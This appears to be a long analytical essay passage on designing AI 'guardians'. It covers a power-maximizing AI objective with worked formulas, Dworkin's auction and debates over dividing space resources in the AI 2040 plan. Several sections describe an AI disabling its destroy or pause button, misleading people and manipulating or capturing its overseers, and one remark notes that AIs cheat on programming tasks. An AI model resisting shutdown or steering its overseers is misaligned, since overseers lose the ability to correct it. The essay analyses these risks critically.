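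With Nussbaum's list, a guardian knows what it must provide, and people can point to anything it has failed to provide. But a guardian that fixed a list in 1947 might still be using it, even if it were out of date. Sen would leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion, which avoids this problem only if people can hold that discussion without the guardian steering it.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

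In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI whose only aim is to increase human power, which they define as the ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. They count almost every possible goal, so they don't need to list the ones that matter. Their definitions build on one another and are given here in slightly simplified notation.

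A goal g is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Ada is at the sea on Sunday. U(s, g) is 1 if state s belongs to g and 0 if it doesn't. Every state must belong to at least one possible goal. The AI doesn't try to find out which goal Ada has.

**What she expects.** If Ada has goal g and takes action a in state s, she estimates her prospects as

Qᵐ(s, g, a) = E min E′[U(s′, g) + γVᵐ(s′, g)].

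The next state is s′, and E′ averages over what might happen next. The "min" means she assumes the AI will do the worst thing it hasn't publicly ruled out. E averages over what she expects other people to do, though her expectations may be mistaken. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later success count for less. Vᵐ(s′, g) is her estimate of her prospects from the next state onwards, calculated as the average of Qᵐ over the actions she might take.

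**What she does.** The AI predicts her behaviour as a mixture of habit and imperfect reasoning:

π(s, g) = νπ⁰(s, g) + (1 − ν) softmax(βQᵐ).

π gives the probability of each action, π⁰ is her habit, and ν is how much of her behaviour is habitual. The softmax picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power βQᵐ. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best action.

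**What she can really achieve.** The AI then makes its own estimate,

Vᵉ(s, g) = E[U(s′, g) + γVᵉ(s′, g)],

where E now averages over what it thinks everyone will do, including itself. Apart from discounting, Vᵉ is the probability that Ada reaches the goal if she has it. Suppose a bus would certainly take her to the sea, β is 3, and a fifth of her behaviour follows a habit of staying at home. When she reasons, she catches the bus with a probability of e³/(e³ + 1), or 0.95. Her overall chance is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76.

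**Individual power.** The AI adds up these chances over all her possible goals:

X = Σ Vᵉ(s, g)^ζ and W = log₂ X.

W is her power in bits. If she can reach any of eight goals for certain, X is 8 and W is 3. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, gives her 0 bits, because X is 4 × (½)² = 1.

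**Everyone's power now.** Writing Xₕ for person h's total, the AI scores a state as

R(s) = −(Σ 1/Xₕ^ξ)^η.

The sum runs over all people. ξ sets how averse the AI is to inequality between people, and η, which is greater than 1, sets how averse it is to accepting bad times for everybody in exchange for good ones.

**Power over time.** The total from now on is T(s) = R(s) + γᵣE[T(s′)], where γᵣ is the AI's own discount factor. For each action, the AI calculates Qᵣ, the expected value of γᵣT(s′) after that action. It then picks the action with a probability proportional to 1/(−Qᵣ)^βᵣ. Qᵣ is always negative, so values closer to zero are better. With βᵣ = 5, the AI picks an action scoring −1 over one scoring −2 about 32 times out of 33. Heitzig and Potham don't make it always pick the best action, partly because their measure surely leaves out some aspects of power. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's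 theorem describes how full optimisation can harm whatever a measure omits.

This scheme handles the case of the widows near Calcutta quite well. The AI counts medical treatment among a widow's possible goals even if she never asks for it. If habit would keep her away from an open clinic, the AI treats the habit as a limit on her power, not as evidence that she is content. But this also gives the AI a reason to change people's habits, including some that people like.

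### How the sum treats the weakest

Suppose a guardian can give Ada and Ben eight options each, or give Ada two and Ben 32. Both allocations total 6 bits of power. With Heitzig and Potham's choice of ξ = 1, the equal allocation is much better.

| Allocation | Ada | Ben | Total bits | 1/X for Ada plus 1/X for Ben | Aggregate power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 8 options (3 bits) | 8 options (3 bits) | 6 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
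| Uneven | 2 options (1 bit) | 32 options (5 bits) | 6 | 0.53 | 0.91 bits |

The last column converts the score back into bits. No number of extra options for Ben could make the uneven allocation as good as the even one, because Ada's term alone is 0.5. With a smaller ξ, enough options for Ben would make up for Ada's loss, about 68 at ξ = 0.25 and about 40 at ξ = 0.1.

Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 so that the AI would not take away a person's last choice between two options to give someone else more choice. This protection holds when only one other person would gain, but it can fail when two would. If Ada, Ben and Clara have two options each, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. If Ada is left with one option and the others get five each, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which the AI considers an improvement.

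A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives a similar measure from axioms and proves a general rule. If everyone starts with two options, gains to k others cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last choice as long as k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. For this to hold against gains to everyone else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33. But then, if one person had no choice at all, the guardian would cut everyone else from 1,024 options to eight to give that person a hundredth of a bit. The choice of ξ is a value judgement, and neither 1 nor 33 looks obviously right.

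The exponent η works similarly over time. Suppose Ada has two options today and four tomorrow, while Ben has four today and two tomorrow. The AI prefers this to Ada and Ben each having two today and four tomorrow.

When two people get the same power from the same resources, the AI usually splits them equally. Suppose instead that Ada's illness means each unit of resources gives her half a bit of power, while each unit gives Ben one bit, and there are ten units. With ξ = 1, the best division is six units for Ada and four for Ben, which leaves them with 3 and 4 bits. A guardian maximising total bits would give Ben everything. The AI's division reflects Sen's point that some people need more resources to do the same thing, though Ada still ends up with less power than Ben.

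### One locked door

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham test the objective in a single simulation, a small grid with one robot and one human. The human wants to reach a green square behind a locked door that they cannot open. The robot doesn't know this goal. It treats every open square as a possible goal and learns by trial and error, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1.

In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. It earned its largest rewards for opening areas that the human couldn't reach before. This is a reasonable first test of whether an AI can help someone without knowing her aim. It included only one human, so it couldn't test fairness between people, and the robot would have scored no lower if the human had wanted to stay where she was.

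One of the other cases Heitzig and Potham worked out by hand, in the 2026 paper, concerns a person who makes a mistake 10% of the time when giving or confirming an order. With a discount factor of 0.99, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89 if the AI obeys immediately. It rises to 0.964 if the AI asks her to confirm once but falls to 0.958 if it asks twice, so the AI asks once and then obeys.

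### People who want only a few things

The measure gives every possible goal the same weight. Suppose an elderly man wants only to tend his wife's grave in a quiet valley, which is one of eight goals he can reach for certain. The guardian floods the valley to make a lake, which removes that goal and adds twenty others, such as sailing and water-skiing. He can now reach 27 goals, so his measured power rises from 3 bits to nearly 5, even though he can no longer do the only thing he wanted.

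A defender of the capability approach can answer that nobody has to take up an option, so offering more doesn't harm someone who wants little. That is true as long as the new options leave the old ones unchanged and don't make choosing harder. Heitzig and Potham's AI does account for the difficulty of choosing. In their model, someone choosing among k drinks gets the one she wants with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), so her chance falls as the menu grows. Her measured power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 19 drinks when β = 3 and ζ = 2.

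But with 19 drinks on the menu, she gets the one she wants only 53% of the time, compared with 83% with five. The AI still prefers the longer menu because it offers more possible drinks. She has only ever ordered tea, so the shorter menu is better for her.

Heitzig and Potham don't have their AI simply learn what a person prefers, such as tea, because preferences change, behaviour doesn't reveal exactly what they are, and any prediction of them is uncertain. An AI that was sure a person preferred tea might also remove alternatives that person would want next year. Their AI assumes that goals can change at any time, which gives it a reason to keep options open and to let people correct it. It needs only general knowledge of what humans might want, not a record of each person's preferences.

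But somebody has to decide what counts as one goal. A library adds no more power than a fishing pier if reading is a single goal, but far more if reading each of its 1,000 books is a separate goal. Dividing everybody's goals by the same factor changes nothing, but dividing only reading favours readers. Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the goals from language models, which have learned from large amounts of text how people describe what they want. This would replace Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities with a very long list, which nobody has read. In 2026 Heitzig and Potham acknowledged that a badly chosen set of goals could make the AI's estimates convenient but wrong.

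They also suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight, but can unlearn them. That would probably save the grave, but it would also bring back the problem of adaptive preferences, since the widows near Calcutta gave no sign of wanting a doctor.

### When interference is unjustified

London and Heidari handle the old man's case differently, by keeping track of his own values. In their model, a person turns resources into ways of living, and how well this works depends on her abilities and on the society around her. Write L for the set of lives open to her, and v(b) for how well a life b serves each of her considered goals. Her best available lives are

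M(L, v) = all b in L such that no b′ in L has v(b′) > v(b),

where "greater" means at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. There may be several such lives, because a person need not have a single scale for comparing her career with her family.

They hold that treatment of a person is permissible only if it meets two conditions. First, it must leave her at least one life above the basic minimum for every central capability, such as those on Nussbaum's list. Second, if L′ is the set of lives open to her afterwards, then for every b in M(L, v) there must be some b′ in L′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b). Flooding the valley violates the second condition, no matter how many new lives it makes possible.

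Paternalism, on this account, means replacing L with a set that someone else thinks best for her. London and Heidari's example of the justified kind has two friends talking on a subway platform. One of them, absorbed in the conversation, boards a downtown train by mistake, and the other pulls him off. Four conditions make this acceptable:

1. The friend knows what he would choose if he were thinking clearly, given his own values.
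2. He is ignorant of a fact that would change his choice.
3. There is no way to tell him in time.
4. Pulling him off does him no more harm than missing his train would.

If any of these conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified. London and Heidari give the example of someone who installs a monitoring system for an older relative who cares more about privacy than safety.

The third condition severely limits a guardian, because a guardian can nearly always talk to people. The second protects the experienced climber, who knows the accident figures. London and Heidari say that society may reasonably prohibit climbing steep mountains without safety gear, but that if the ban is for the climbers' own good, its justification depends on these conditions, which a well-informed climber doesn't meet. The definition therefore agrees with Feinberg's soft paternalism in most cases, and it is just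 as hard to apply when nobody is sure what a person's considered values are.

Heitzig and Potham's AI cannot meet the first condition, because it has no view of what the climber would choose. But it might well refuse her the ropes. Suppose she can reach 1,000 goals in an ordinary year, has 40 years left, and can reach ten more goals during a season's climbing. With ξ = 1, and ignoring η and discounting, the ropes reduce her term in the sum from 1/1,000 to 1/1,010, an improvement of about 0.00001. If death leaves her with a single outcome, her term rises to 1, a loss of nearly 1 a year for 40 years. The AI would therefore refuse any climb with a risk of death above about 1 in 4 million, whereas the hedonist guardian agreed to a risk of 1 in 200. An objective built to expand what people can do could thus be far more protective than one built to make them happy, because it gives so much weight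 to the loss of all choice.

### Power over other people

A goal can be any state of the world, so one of Ada's goals might be that Ben is locked in his house. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to be especially unlikely to give anyone the means to harm others, because its objective penalizes inequality. They have not studied how one person's ability to influence another should count.

The formula doesn't always produce that reluctance. Suppose Ada can reach two goals and Ben ten, so with ξ = 1 the sum is 1/2 + 1/10 = 0.6. The guardian could give Ada a switch that locks Ben in, which adds a third goal she can reach. It assumes that she is equally likely to have any of the three goals and that Ben can reach only the goal of staying at home when locked in, so he has a 2/3 chance of reaching each of his other nine. With ζ = 2, his X is 1 + 9 × (2/3)² = 5. The sum falls to 1/3 + 1/5, or about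 0.53, so the guardian gives Ada the switch.

If Ada had also started with ten goals, the same switch would make the score worse and the guardian would refuse. Penalizing inequality protects people from those who are already powerful, but it can also give weaker people power over stronger ones. Excluding goals about controlling other people would prevent this, though someone would have to decide whether wanting a quiet neighbour is such a goal.

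Leaving people out of the sum can be worse. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase only the user's "empowerment", an older measure of how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant that had not learned to favour the user. A scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for one manager would similarly limit what her colleagues can do. The trained assistant's objective left out the bystander, whereas Heitzig and Potham's AI would count both people. The experiment therefore supports counting everyone, but it did not test how well Heitzig and Potham's formula does so.

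### Who keeps the final say

People could score highly on this measure of power even if the AI makes every important decision. The score depends on how likely Ada is to reach each goal, given how the AI will behave. If the AI reliably does whatever she asks, she scores as highly as she would if she could do it all herself. Pettit would say she has a kind master, because her power depends on the AI continuing to do what she asks.

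In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It will usually enable the pause button, but may disable it if it thinks its help is very valuable. It will usually disable the destroy button, since pressing it would permanently deprive people of the AI's help. Heitzig and Potham say it will leave that button working only if it thinks people are very unlikely to press it. A guardian that supplies everyone's food would therefore disable its destroy button unless it was confident that people wouldn't use it.

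The AI might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals, and it might gain more power than it gives, for instance by sharing research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when human power rises by the AI's measure, but they suggest a penalty for misleading people about each other.

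But the AI also has an incentive to limit itself. Because Ada assumes the worst about anything the AI hasn't ruled out, it can increase her power by making binding promises, such as labelling a button and always doing what the label describes. People can plan around these promises, but the AI chooses which ones to make.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an AI could undermine human control even if it doesn't measure welfare as power. He separates the people whose welfare an AI promotes from the far fewer who can overrule it, such as its operators and regulators. An AI that truly values human welfare gains nothing by killing humanity. But overseers may also step in because of lawsuits or political pressure, which can interfere with the AI's work. The AI could reduce that risk by controlling what overseers see or by making itself too useful to switch off. This could happen without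 anyone being hungry or unhappy, and the off switch would still work even though nobody would ever use it.

Clark works out when a welfare goal would deter an AI from capturing its overseers in this way. The AI's net gain is

N = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d) − S,

with all the amounts measured as fractions of the most its goal could achieve. The attempt succeeds with probability q and then recovers Δ of what oversight would have cost. It takes effort c. With probability p it provokes an intervention that costs d′ instead of the usual expected loss d. S is what the AI loses because captured overseers contribute less.

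Manipulating the overseers also harms them, which counts against this gain. If they make up a fraction ρ of the population, and manipulation destroys a fraction μ of each one's welfare, the AI loses μρ. The welfare goal deters manipulation only if N ≤ μρ. Since μ cannot exceed 1, ρ must be at least N.

Suppose the attempt has a 50% chance of recovering 0.01, and its three costs are 0.001 each. Then N is 0.005 − 0.003 = 0.002, so at least 0.2% of humanity, or about 16 million people, would have to hold the veto. Clark's rough estimate for today's leading laboratories and their regulators is 20,000 people, or 0.00025% of the world's 8.1 billion.

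This simple comparison assumes that the most the AI could achieve equals the whole population's welfare. Clark says he has no evidence for that, and an AI with a modest job might well be deterred. The assumption is more natural for a guardian on which everyone depends. Clark also doesn't estimate N. If overseers rarely intervene, capturing them may not be worth the effort.

The result also depends on what counts as welfare. For a hedonist guardian, μ is about zero, because an overseer who is fooled but content has lost no welfare. Nussbaum's list includes control over one's environment, which belongs to everyone the guardian governs, so capturing the overseers harms the whole population. If each person loses 1% of their welfare, the loss is 0.01, which is enough to deter the guardian in the example. A rule that forbids manipulating overseers, whatever the gain, would also prevent the capture.

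Heitzig and Potham's objective rewards freedom, but it doesn't protect the veto in this way, because stopping the AI is only one goal among many. Suppose everyone has 1,000 options. With ξ = 1, taking the veto from 20,000 overseers lowers the sum by 0.02, while giving each of 8.3 billion people one extra option raises it by about 8,300. Heitzig and Potham mention counting the collective power of groups as an alternative. This might help, since people usually restrain a ruler together.

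Clark's argument applies only to an AI that sees no benefit to itself in being corrected. An AI that expects its overseers to catch some of its mistakes has a reason to keep them well informed. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small constant risk that it will start acting at random or even reducing people's power. This might have a similar effect, because a guardian that took this risk seriously would want people to be able to manage without it, and might leave the destroy button connected.

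## Equal shares that can be sold: the AI 2040 plan

Heitzig and Potham's AI has to estimate how many goals each person could reach. A guardian could skip that estimate by giving everyone an equal share of its resources and letting people trade. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a similar way to divide the stars.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, released the plan in July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) covered it on July 9. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments slow AI development together, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, names six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt also wrote the notes on how little it would take an AI to spare Earth.

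AI 2040 is a plan for humans advised by AIs. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. Superintelligences then work out with those governments how to settle space. The writers moved this part into an Epilogue and a supplement on space governance because they feared that discussing auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

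### Who gets which stars

In the Epilogue, people receive claims to space resources and may sell them. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the announcement of the plan, put the average claim at a ten-billionth of everything within reach. If the 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars were divided equally among 8.3 billion people, each person would get about 240 billion, or more than two galaxies the size of the Milky Way.

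*If the stars were given out today* calculates what people would get if the same stars were divided in proportion to their current wealth.

| Net worth | Share of population | Average number of stars per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than $10,000 | 39.5% | 3 billion |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 74 billion |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 600 billion |
| More than $1 million | 1.5% | 8 trillion |

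An equal division would give the poorest group about 75 times as much as a division by wealth would. But the equality might not last, because owners can exchange their claims for assets on Earth, and some people have far more of those than others. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critique that appeared the same month, says the Epilogue openly accepts that wealthy people will buy up other people's galaxies, and that it treats a permanent underclass, rich by the standards of 2026, as a tolerable downside of an otherwise wonderful future.

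The rest of the scheme mixes things that happen in the Epilogue with options that the authors only consider.

| Element | Its place in the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Claims that owners can sell | The Epilogue depicts it |
| Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture | The Epilogue depicts them, and the supplement discusses how hard they are to define |
| A tenth of resources for people who behaved altruistically | The Epilogue offers it as a partial correction |
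| A waiting period before anyone may sell | The supplement considers it and calls it somewhat paternalistic |
| Release in stages: 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on | The authors float it as an option |
| An AI on every spacecraft to enforce property rights | The supplement suggests it as one possible method |

One of the authors wrote in the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A* that, by this stage, people should in practice hand most such questions to the AIs. The authors sketched particular answers so that readers could picture a solution. The same author conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. If the AIs settled these questions, they would be making most of a guardian's decisions, whatever formal powers human governments kept.

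### Dworkin's auction

The best-known argument for equal shares that people can trade comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who compared paternalism to insurance). In *What is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources* (1981), he imagines shipwreck survivors dividing up an uninhabited island. Giving everyone an identical pile of goods could be unfair. If someone had turned all the island's resources into plovers' eggs and old claret, equal piles would suit only people who like them.

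The survivors hold an auction. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which are worthless except as money. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to bid differently. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. Everyone had the same money, so anyone who wanted someone else's bundle could have bought it.

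Suppose Ada, Ben and Clara have 100 tokens each, and the auctioneer has 30 hectares of coast and 180 units of energy. Ada is ill, and the machine that keeps her alive uses 60 units of energy. She pays for that first and splits her remaining tokens equally between coast and more energy. Ben loves the sea and spends 80 tokens on coast and 20 on energy. Clara spends 20 on coast and 80 on energy. Everything sells if a hectare costs 4 tokens and a unit of energy costs 1.

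| | Coast, auction only | Energy, auction only | Coast, with insurance | Energy, with insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 5 hectares | 80 (60 for the machine) | 10 hectares | 100 (60 for the machine) |
| Ben | 20 hectares | 20 | 16 hectares | 16 |
| Clara | 5 hectares | 80 | 4 hectares | 64 |

After the auction, Ada and Clara own the same things, so neither can envy the other's bundle. Yet Clara has 80 units to enjoy and Ada has 20. Dworkin saw that the auction alone would treat illness unfairly, so he added a hypothetical insurance market. He asks how much cover people would have bought if they had known the odds of each illness but not who would get it. Here each person has a 1 in 3 chance of needing 60 tokens' worth of energy, so full cover costs 20 tokens. If all three would have bought it, everyone pays 20 tokens, which covers Ada's machine and leaves each person 80 tokens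 for everything else. In this example the prices happen to stay the same.

The insurance also limits what Ada can claim. If her machine needed 170 of the 180 units, covering it would take more than half of everyone's tokens, and most people would probably insure for less. A guardian using Dworkin's method could then refuse some of Ada's care without comparing her welfare with Clara's. But it would have to guess how much insurance people would have bought in a market that never existed, and cautious people would have bought more than gamblers.

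Ben's love of the sea is what philosophers call an expensive taste. Suppose he is miserable with his 20 hectares because he dreams of owning a whole bay. A guardian that equalised welfare would take land from Clara to make him happier. Dworkin would refuse, since the price of coast already reflects how much the others want it, and giving Ben more would leave them with less than an equal share. Dworkin sees Ada's illness differently because she would get rid of it if she could, whereas Ben is glad to love the sea and wouldn't insure against it. He treats a craving like an illness if the person wishes she didn't have it.

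The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in 1989 that people often don't choose their tastes. Ben may like the coast because he grew up on a beach, and living there would take almost none of his tokens if nobody else wanted to. The objection is strong in the case of the old man who wants only to tend his wife's grave. In a fair auction, twenty water-skiers could each bid a little and together outbid him for the valley, leaving him with tokens that couldn't buy anything he wanted.

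*AI 2040* differs from the auction in scale, but the difference in starting wealth matters more. Dworkin's survivors have equal money, whereas people in the Epilogue have equal claims but very unequal fortunes. If Ben brought another 300 inherited tokens to the auction without insurance, he would get nearly 28 of the 30 hectares. Ada would be left with 0.7 hectares and 6 units of energy after running her machine. A claim would protect her better, because Ben could get part of it only at a price she accepted. But the Epilogue's arrangement fails the envy test before anyone trades, because Ada would rather have a claim and a fortune than a claim alone.

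Dworkin also rejected what he called starting-gate theories, in which people begin equal and then keep whatever they end up with. He accepted inequality that results from people's choices, but not from talent or luck. On his view, a woman who sells her galaxy to pay for a long party has no complaint about being poorer afterwards, but her grandchildren might, because they didn't make that choice.

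### Selling years of life

Most luxuries add less benefit the more of them people have. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that this is not true of years of life. Energy keeps a mind running, and a thousand galaxies can supply about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. The owner of one galaxy would therefore die roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when powerful AI arrived. The paper concedes that the poorer owner would live for an extremely long time and that humanity would still be lucky to get the plan's future.

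The physics that determines how long such a life could last is poorly understood, but the Sun gives a rough idea. Over its ten-billion-year life, it gives off enough energy to run a 100-watt body for about 4 × 10³⁴ years, if someone could store it all. A person who sold 240 billion stars and kept one would still be provided for on a scale far beyond anything today. A thousandfold inequality between lives that long seems much less terrible than one between a life of 80 years and a life of a month.

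The critic answers that wealth removes old causes of death and exposes new ones. Few people in rich countries starve, but some still die because they are homeless or can't get a medicine. A guardian could address this worry with a guaranteed minimum that rises as new needs appear. That minimum would not satisfy a commenter on the same post, who thinks property gives its owners power. In the commenter's view, rich owners can pay for laws that make them richer, so the inequality would grow until the poor lost what they had.

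The critique compares the plan with the privatisation of Russian state companies in the 1990s. The government gave ordinary Russians vouchers that they could exchange for shares. Most people sold cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. The comparison is partly right, because many Russians had no idea what a share was worth, and nobody knows what a galaxy is worth either. But Russians also sold in a hurry because inflation was destroying their savings, while people in *AI 2040* would not need to sell. By Astral Codex Ten's account, every citizen gets a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. A ban on selling vouchers also would not have stopped Russia's oligarchs from gaining some of their best companies in 1995 and 1996 through a separate scheme, in which banks lent the government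 money with shares in state companies as collateral.

One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people. At $1 million each, 8.3 billion claims would cost $8.3 quadrillion, about 18 times the world's wealth in 2022. But the plan expects output to double in some years, and four doublings would multiply wealth by 16. Whether the rich could then buy most of the claims would depend on who owned the new wealth.

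Inequality might also shrink after the sales. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander suggests that voters may lose patience with immortal, unemployed plutocrats and tax them until their fortunes grow more slowly than the economy, which would eventually make everyone equal. He thinks this is fairly likely. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an earlier version of the critique, adds that people now defend inequality because it rewards work or because they hope to become rich themselves. Neither reason would apply if AIs did all the work. Taxes could reduce inequality only if voters still had power over the owners, which is the point in dispute.

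The prospect of permanent shares could do harm long before anyone reaches another star. If people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when powerful AI arrives, they have a reason to take reckless risks and to fight safety rules that delay their profits. The critic credits the supplement with recognising a similar danger, that people who expect resources to be divided according to bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for a stronger position.

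### Forbidding the sale

The critic's main proposal is to let people use their shares but never transfer them. Owners could not sell a share, borrow against it or grant a thousand-year lease on it. American law similarly bars people from selling their organs, signing away their Social Security benefits or selling themselves into slavery, even willingly.

The obvious objection to such a ban is that it is paternalistic and stops trades that both sides want. Suppose the old man's valley belongs to Ben, who would like another galaxy. The old man has more than two galaxies and would gladly trade two that he will never visit for the valley, but the ban forbids it. A guardian that cited his future welfare would be overriding an informed choice, and the cash trials in Mexico and Kenya give it little reason to assume that he would choose foolishly. The comparison with slavery doesn't fit him either,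 since he would still be free after giving up the stars.

A better defence of the ban is that it protects other people. One sale does almost no harm, but if five billion people sell to a hundred buyers, those buyers may be able to dominate everyone, including people who refused to sell. Mill allowed society to prevent harm to others, so limiting sales for this reason need not be paternalistic. But a cap on how much anyone may own would prevent the same harm more directly. If there were also a rule against selling one's last few stars, the old man could have his valley and still stay alive for as long as he liked.

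Any of these rules would need policing. The critic expects owners to mine their shares and send the output to Earth, and presumably they could sell that output. A buyer could then pay the old man today for everything his galaxies will ever produce, which would amount to buying the galaxies. A buyer could also get around a waiting period by paying now for a promise to transfer the claim later. A waiting period would still give people time to learn what they own, which would have helped the Russians who couldn't value their vouchers.

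### Leaving most of the sky unowned

A mistake in the first distribution would matter less if most resources had no owner yet. The critic suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell, 1,000 light years thick, to a later competition or civic process. The first region holds roughly ten million stars, or about one for every 800 people, so nearly all resources would be left to allocate later.

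*AI 2040*'s own version is more generous at the start, releasing a tenth of the reachable stars, or 24 billion per person. Little would be lost by waiting to release the rest. If nobody expanded into it for a thousand years, only about one part in 5 million of the reachable volume would move out of reach. But if each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth would stay unallocated for ten billion years, and much of it would be out of reach unless somebody had settled it in the meantime. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also favours delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary.

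Later rounds would let people correct earlier ones, but somebody would have to stop early settlers from taking the unallocated stars. People who had used their first share to make themselves cleverer might also win every later competition. The critic recognises this and says the rounds would need some adjustment to stay fair.

If the tenth for altruists is handed out all at once, there is no similar chance to correct mistakes. If 1% of people qualified, each would get ten equal shares on top of their own, which would give people a strong reason to appear altruistic. The critic expects people to game the test, and doubts that many would choose to be good in the hope of a prize when they could accumulate wealth instead. The test would also require some way to measure goodness, and equal shares were attractive partly because they avoided having to measure people at all.

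### Copies and children

A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* pointed out that people could exploit later rounds of distribution by cloning themselves. Suppose each round gives an equal share to everyone alive, and a woman who has uploaded her brain doubles her number of copies every year. After 33 years there are 8.6 billion of her, slightly more than everybody else combined, and she collects about half of the next round.

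The critic would count all copies of a person as one owner. That removes the incentive to make copies, but after a century apart, one copy may be a monk on Mars and another a banker on Earth, and each would have reason to resent living on a billionth of a share. The guardian would have to decide when a copy becomes a separate person. Children raise the same problem as copies, because parents could have thousands and bring them up to obey. The critic thinks that deliberately controlling children's values this way could violate the plan's universal rights.

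A guardian could instead fix the list of owners on one date and let everyone born later inherit or buy. Nobody would gain stars by having children, but the children's shares would depend on their parents. If a couple owns two shares and has two children, each child inherits one share; if they have ten, each inherits a fifth of a share. Without a limit on the number of people, even the reachable universe would relieve scarcity only temporarily. If the population doubled every 30 years, the average holding would fall from 240 billion stars to one in about 1,100 years, long before anyone could reach most of them.

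### Living on somebody else's share

An owner with two galaxies could fill them with people, and those people would have no claim of their own. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious and secular fanatics, and doubted that bans on slavery and torture come close to preventing the harm such owners might do. Another replied that the likely alternative is a war over whose values will prevail. Religious wars used to be common, and an agreement to live and let live has worked better than most other deals.

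Toleration between neighbours doesn't protect the people inside a share from its owner. The second commenter suggested a right to leave. This would help an adult who had a spacecraft and somewhere to go, but a child born two million light years from the nearest other settlement might have neither, and might never want to leave. The second commenter doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years. A third asked what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful, and others from copying them to show their loyalty. The second expected this to affect only a small part of the universe, because few people are both religiously orthodox and strategic about superintelligence. The third answered that nobody needs to be strategic, because among billions of believers somebody is bound to ask, and others would then copy them.

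The universal rights also need definitions. The supplement says that even an advanced superintelligence might have to reflect at some length on what the bans on torture and slavery cover, and it asks what counts as a negative experience. The answer could determine whether an owner's treatment of a galaxy of digital minds counts as schooling or torture.

To enforce these rights, the supplement suggests that every spacecraft carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence, which would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends its duties to preventing vast suffering and weapons that could destroy the universe. The watchman would always be stronger than the colony, would audit how people used their computers, and would stop any ship from leaving without a copy of the watchman aboard. Beyond these duties, it would let the inhabitants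 govern themselves. Each colony needs its own watchman because news of a crime could take millions of years to reach the next galaxy.

This guardian has a short list of duties, but it brings the familiar dangers. Forethought warns that a bad set of rules could become permanent and that one bug could affect every colony at once. Using watchmen of different designs would make them less likely to all fail together, but more likely that at least one fails. The proposal also depends on strong guarantees that a watchman would enforce only its narrow list, and Forethought would probably oppose it without them. If a watchman switched itself off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, it would leave the people inside each galaxy unprotected.

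### Whether a superintelligence would respect property

All of this assumes that a claim to a galaxy will be honored once superintelligence exists. Simon Lermen's January 2026 essay *On owning galaxies* calls that assumption a failure of imagination. Lermen is responding to people who expect to exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, and who worry about an underclass that owns only planets. He thinks human property rights will not survive superintelligence, so there is little point in planning how to divide the galaxies.

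Commenters on *On owning galaxies* discussed whether the AI's makers might be the threat, since the head of an AI company could prefer ruling everything to being one trillionaire among many. He would need to buy off only a few people if the AI cooperated. One commenter replied that property could survive if AIs follow the specifications their developers write. Others answered that AIs still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests they haven't really absorbed them.

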